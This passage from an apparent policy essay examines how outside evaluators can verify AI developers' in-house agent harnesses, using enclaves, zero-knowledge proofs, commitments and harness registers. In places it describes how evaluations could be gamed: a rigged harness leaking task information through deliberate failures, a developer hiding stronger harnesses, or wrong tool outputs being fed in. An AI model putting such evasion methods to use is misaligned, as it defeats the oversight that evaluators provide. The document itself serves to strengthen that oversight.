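The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right. If OpenAI's is right, employees can break confidentiality rules even when talking to an evaluator the company works with. If the researchers' is right, employees can lose their jobs over conversations they believed they were supposed to have. Either way, an engineer who knows about an undisclosed harness has a reason to stay quiet unless the rules are very clear. Advance approval could help by letting employees know that a conversation is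 allowed, but the company would also need to specify which subjects they could discuss.

An OpenAI policy recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. OpenAI also runs an anonymous internal line for raising concerns. METR and Apollo Research are not government agencies, so an engineer cannot assume that this right covers conversations with them.

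### Independence, staff and the right to end access

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some close personal relationships as conflicts of interest.

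METR takes no payment from companies for this work, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also publicly called the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, which suggests that it is independent. The objection about authority remains, because METR could not make Anthropic hand over a harness.

Qualified evaluators are harder to find than money. METR took part in the gpt-oss review, the four-company pilot and the embedded work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes with only a small team. A parity test needs people who can build a strong harness themselves, because otherwise they might not notice a badly set up in-house one. More evaluators would also make it possible to repeat a comparison. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests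 important alongside access.

Using the same few evaluators everywhere also creates a problem for developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Developers can limit what evaluators take away by keeping the code on their own machines, giving out temporary accounts and recording which files evaluators open. But evaluators could still easily remember a clever harness design, which is often easy to copy, so a developer might reasonably let them set tasks for its most valuable harness without showing them the code.

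All these arrangements also depend on the developer's continued consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Until a law like that passes, evaluators have to consider whether asking to see a sensitive harness will endanger the rest of their access.

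A developer might still agree to publish the result of a parity test, since the size of the gap reveals little about the harness's design. The public could then see whether the test harness was strong enough, but would have to trust that the inspector had run the right harness with the right model.

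## Proving which agent and harness were run

Technical attestation is cryptographic or hardware evidence that a computer ran particular software on particular inputs. It would let the public check which harness ran without relying on an inspector's word, and let an evaluator compare two harnesses without seeing the developer's code.

### Hashes, commitments, enclaves and proofs

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of a prompt gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Someone who has the original file's hash can therefore check whether another file is identical to it, but can't reconstruct the original from the hash.

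A developer can commit to a harness without revealing it by publishing the harness's hash before a test. This is called a commitment. If the developer later swaps in another harness, its hash won't match the published one. An outsider might guess the text of a short script and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the developer first adds a long random number $r$ and publishes $c=H(\text{harness}\,\|\,r)$, where $H$ is the hash procedure and $\|$ joins the two pieces.

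A commitment doesn't show that anyone ran the file. To prove that someone did, the parties can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the list of hashes with its key. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. To learn which software the hashes stand for, an outsider has to rebuild it from public source code and get the same hashes.

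This protection fails if the cloud company colludes with the chip's manufacturer, if the secret numbers leak, or if the software inside the enclave has a serious flaw. Researchers have also broken enclaves from outside, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several such attacks. Because the signed hashes identify the software version, users can at least reject versions with known weaknesses.

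A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics and needs no trusted chip. The developer commits to a model's weights, runs the model, and proves that the committed weights turn a given prompt into a given output, without revealing the weights. The developer expresses the computation as a huge system of equations that only a correct run satisfies. The verifier checks the equations at random points, where a false result would almost certainly fail. Checking is quick, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

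### A comparison with sealed tasks

An evaluator can combine the two enclave designs into a protocol for comparing harnesses, though neither team has tried this. Suppose the evaluator has 200 network attack tasks, as in the tighter assurance described earlier.

1. The developer commits to its model and its in-house harness, including prompts, tools and settings. The evaluator commits to its own harness, the tasks and the scoring code. Neither side has seen the other's files, so neither can adapt to them.
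2. Both sides agree on a small open-source program, the runner, which will load the two harnesses and give them equal budgets. Each side builds the runner from source and notes its hash.
3. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts the runner. The enclave creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing the runner's hash, the key, and a random number from each side, which shows that the statement is fresh.
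4. Each side checks the statement and sends its files, encrypted with the new key. The runner hashes the files and stops if any hash differs from the commitment.
5. The model attempts every task in both harnesses. Each attempt starts from a clean copy of the task, in a sandbox with no outside connection.
6. The enclave releases two totals, say 48 successes in the in-house harness and 42 in the evaluator's. A signature ties them to the hashes of the model, harnesses, tasks and budget. The enclave then deletes everything and shuts down.

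| Party | What it learns | What it must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The two totals | That the tasks are relevant and the evaluator scores them fairly |
| Evaluator | The two totals | That staff really use the committed harness and model, and that the harness works properly in the enclave |
| Public | The two totals and the hashes | All of the above, and that the two sides did not agree on a convenient test |

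All three also rely on the chip's manufacturer and on whoever checked the runner's code.

The enclave releases only totals because a rigged harness could leak information about the tasks by failing some of them on purpose. If the enclave released separate results for 200 tasks, the harness could send 200 yes-or-no signals. A total has only 201 possible values, so it can carry less information than eight such signals. But a total also hides which tasks each harness solved. Releasing totals for a few groups of tasks would be a reasonable compromise.

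Hidden code is harder to restrict in a harness than in a model. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. Code that runs a model is mostly arithmetic, so a short list of functions may be enough. A harness has to run commands and start other programs, and its list would therefore have to be so broad that most of the protection would come from the sandbox.

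Schnabl and colleagues also record each result in a public log. If both sides agreed beforehand that every run would go into the log, the developer couldn't test ten harnesses and report only the most flattering comparison. It could still test harnesses privately beforehand on its own tasks.

### What prototypes have achieved

When South, Camuto and colleagues used zero-knowledge proofs to certify test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), such proofs were limited to tiny language models. Another system from that year, zkLLM, could handle Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM's proving time at 388 seconds per inference. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a much faster system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large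 language models*. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* summarised FlashProve's results and described a system that proves whole replies.

| Prototype | Model | Evidence | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | Zero-knowledge proof | 46 minutes per token |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Enclave without a graphics processor | 1.84 tokens per second; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
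| Trask and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Enclave with a graphics processor | Less than 5% extra computing |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | Zero-knowledge proof | About 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor |
| Solberg, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Proof that does not fully hide the weights | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |

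Enclaves are now cheap to run. Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5%, a figure from an earlier analysis by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The $5.80 that Schnabl and colleagues paid was about 48 times the cost of using an ordinary graphics processor, mainly because their enclave couldn't use one and ran on a slower processor instead. Their headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of using that slower processor without an enclave. They also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% uncompressed.

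Trask and colleagues ran a Google model on secret prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and staff of the nonprofit AVERI scored the answers. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a dataset. The new test still fell short of the full design. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, which AVERI accepted, and outsiders can't exactly reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of the evidence.

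Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review. These would be a bigger obstacle for harnesses, because staff may edit one every day and each edit changes its hash. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

None of the prototypes in the table tested an agent working through tasks with tools. A Microsoft service comes closer to attesting a harness. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A system prompt is part of a harness, and the same kind of policy could also list tools and control code.

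Zero-knowledge proofs are still expensive for agents. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and Solberg's longest proofs cover 16,384, but an agent's prompt can grow well beyond that. At Solberg's rate, proving one cyber attempt of 50 million tokens would cost about $780 and take one graphics processor 13 days. The 400 attempts in the sealed-task comparison would cost over $300,000 to prove, compared with about $4,000 to run. Most developers' models are probably also far larger than Solberg's.

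Sampling would reduce the number of proofs needed. South and colleagues suggest running the model first and proving selected outputs later. If a developer had faked 5% of the outputs, an evaluator who demanded proofs for 60 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one fake.

Solberg's proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. At about 14% of positions in a test text, this version's top-ranked next token differs from the original model's. Over a long task, the two versions could act quite differently, so a fair comparison of two harnesses would have to run both with the whole-number version.

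*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by checking random samples of the original computation. It also commits the developer to its hidden prompts and settings, which brings the design nearer to attesting a harness. By default, however, it accepts a response even if just under half of the generated tokens break the committed rules. That is strict enough to catch a company that secretly serves customers a cheaper model, but too loose for a parity test, where the developer benefits if its in-house harness scores badly and could ruin an attempt by changing a few tokens at a crucial step. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth of tokens requires 2,073 samples instead of the default 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

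### Proving that no stronger harness exists

Even a perfect proof shows only that a given harness produced a given score. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all harnesses that the developer's staff use. To establish parity with the strongest of them, an evaluator needs an upper limit on

$$\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}} S(h,T,b),$$

where $S(h,T,b)$ is, as before, the success rate in harness $h$ on tasks $T$ with budget $b$. An attested test measures $S$ for one member of the set, which gives only a lower limit on the maximum. A developer could commit to a mediocre harness, and every hash and signature would be valid. Technical attestation is therefore well suited to showing that an agent can do something, and poorly suited to supporting an inability claim.

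A register of in-house agents would help. For each harness, the developer would record a hash, the date and the team that uses it, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. An evaluator could then choose which harness to test, and an executive who signed for the register's completeness would have a specific record to check. The register could be updated automatically every night from the company's shared code to keep up with frequent edits.

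The register won't include a script that somebody kept on their own machine. The company could have its model servers answer only registered harnesses, but an unregistered script can send requests that look the same. A registered harness can also become part of a stronger one. In the zeta function project, the model built a team of subagents on top of Claude Code, so a register that listed only Claude Code would have been accurate but missed most of the setup.

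Inspectors could look for missing entries by sampling logged work. The developer would publish a hash of each day's logs, so that it couldn't edit them after learning which sessions the inspectors had picked. If 1% of sessions used an unregistered harness, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But if the only such session was one expensive run among 100,000, the same sample would include it 0.3% of the time. Inspectors should also examine all the largest runs, including groups of small sessions that belong to one project.

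Sampling can't find work that never reached the logs. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the work in the logs with the work the company's chips could have done. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that capture the network traffic in a data centre. Inspectors would check random samples of the captured records, for instance to confirm that only approved models and harnesses had run. A reader of Naci's LessWrong post about the system objected that data might still reach computers nobody monitors.

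The accounts would also have to be extremely precise. For a company that spends $500 million a month on computing, a $100,000 run like the one against HAWK is 0.02% of its monthly spending and could easily be mistaken for idle chips or failed jobs. Compute accounting is more useful for finding an unregistered agent that many people use every day.

Penalties matter because none of these checks would catch everything. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding a hidden tool and the maximum fine were $1 million, as under SB 53, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. A tool that speeds up research at a large developer could be worth far more. Heavier fines would deter concealment, but they could discourage engineers from admitting that they forgot to register a script. A sensible rule would let engineers register scripts late without punishment and reserve large penalties for deliberate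 concealment.

Together, these measures could support a weaker claim than parity with every harness. For example, if 300 randomly chosen sessions all used registered harnesses, an evaluator could be 95% confident that unregistered ones accounted for no more than about 1% of logged sessions. Combined with attested tests of the registered harnesses, this would be good evidence about the agents staff use every day. It would provide little evidence about rare, expensive runs and none about harnesses built later.

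### Agents that do not fit in an enclave

An enclave has to be closed off to be secure, but many in-house agents are useful because they are connected to other systems. Trask and colleagues describe an operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and applications with little or no ability to send messages out. The agent that found Anthropic's faulty debugging flag needed a live computing cluster. Other agents search the company's code and Slack messages or start jobs on other machines.

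The developer could put a copy of its code in the enclave, along with recorded replies from its other services. This works until the agent makes a request that wasn't recorded. A simulated service could answer new requests, but the test would then depend on how good the simulation was. Zero-knowledge proofs don't solve this either. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' outputs from what is proved, so a developer could feed its agent wrong search results and still prove that the model processed them correctly.

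Staff can also turn a failure into a success by telling a stuck agent to try again, as in the zeta function project. The runner could send a fixed message of encouragement after each failure, but it couldn't reproduce an expert's comments on a half-finished proof. Letting the expert type into the enclave would be more realistic, but the expert would then have to see some of the agent's work, and perhaps the secret tasks.

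Size and hardware also limit these tests. The Gemini test used a single graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of machines. A harness like Cogentic, which runs many agents at once on a large model, would probably need such a cluster. Song notes that this kind of confidential computing doesn't cover Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a developer that uses them would have to move its agent to other hardware for the test.

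Sealed comparisons are therefore most practical for tasks that already run in isolation, such as simulated network attacks and Anthropic's RNA design test. They are least practical for automated AI research, where much of the agent's effectiveness comes from its connections to the company. For that threat model, an inspector who can watch the agent work on the company's own systems would probably learn more. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. METR's staff now work in Anthropic's offices.
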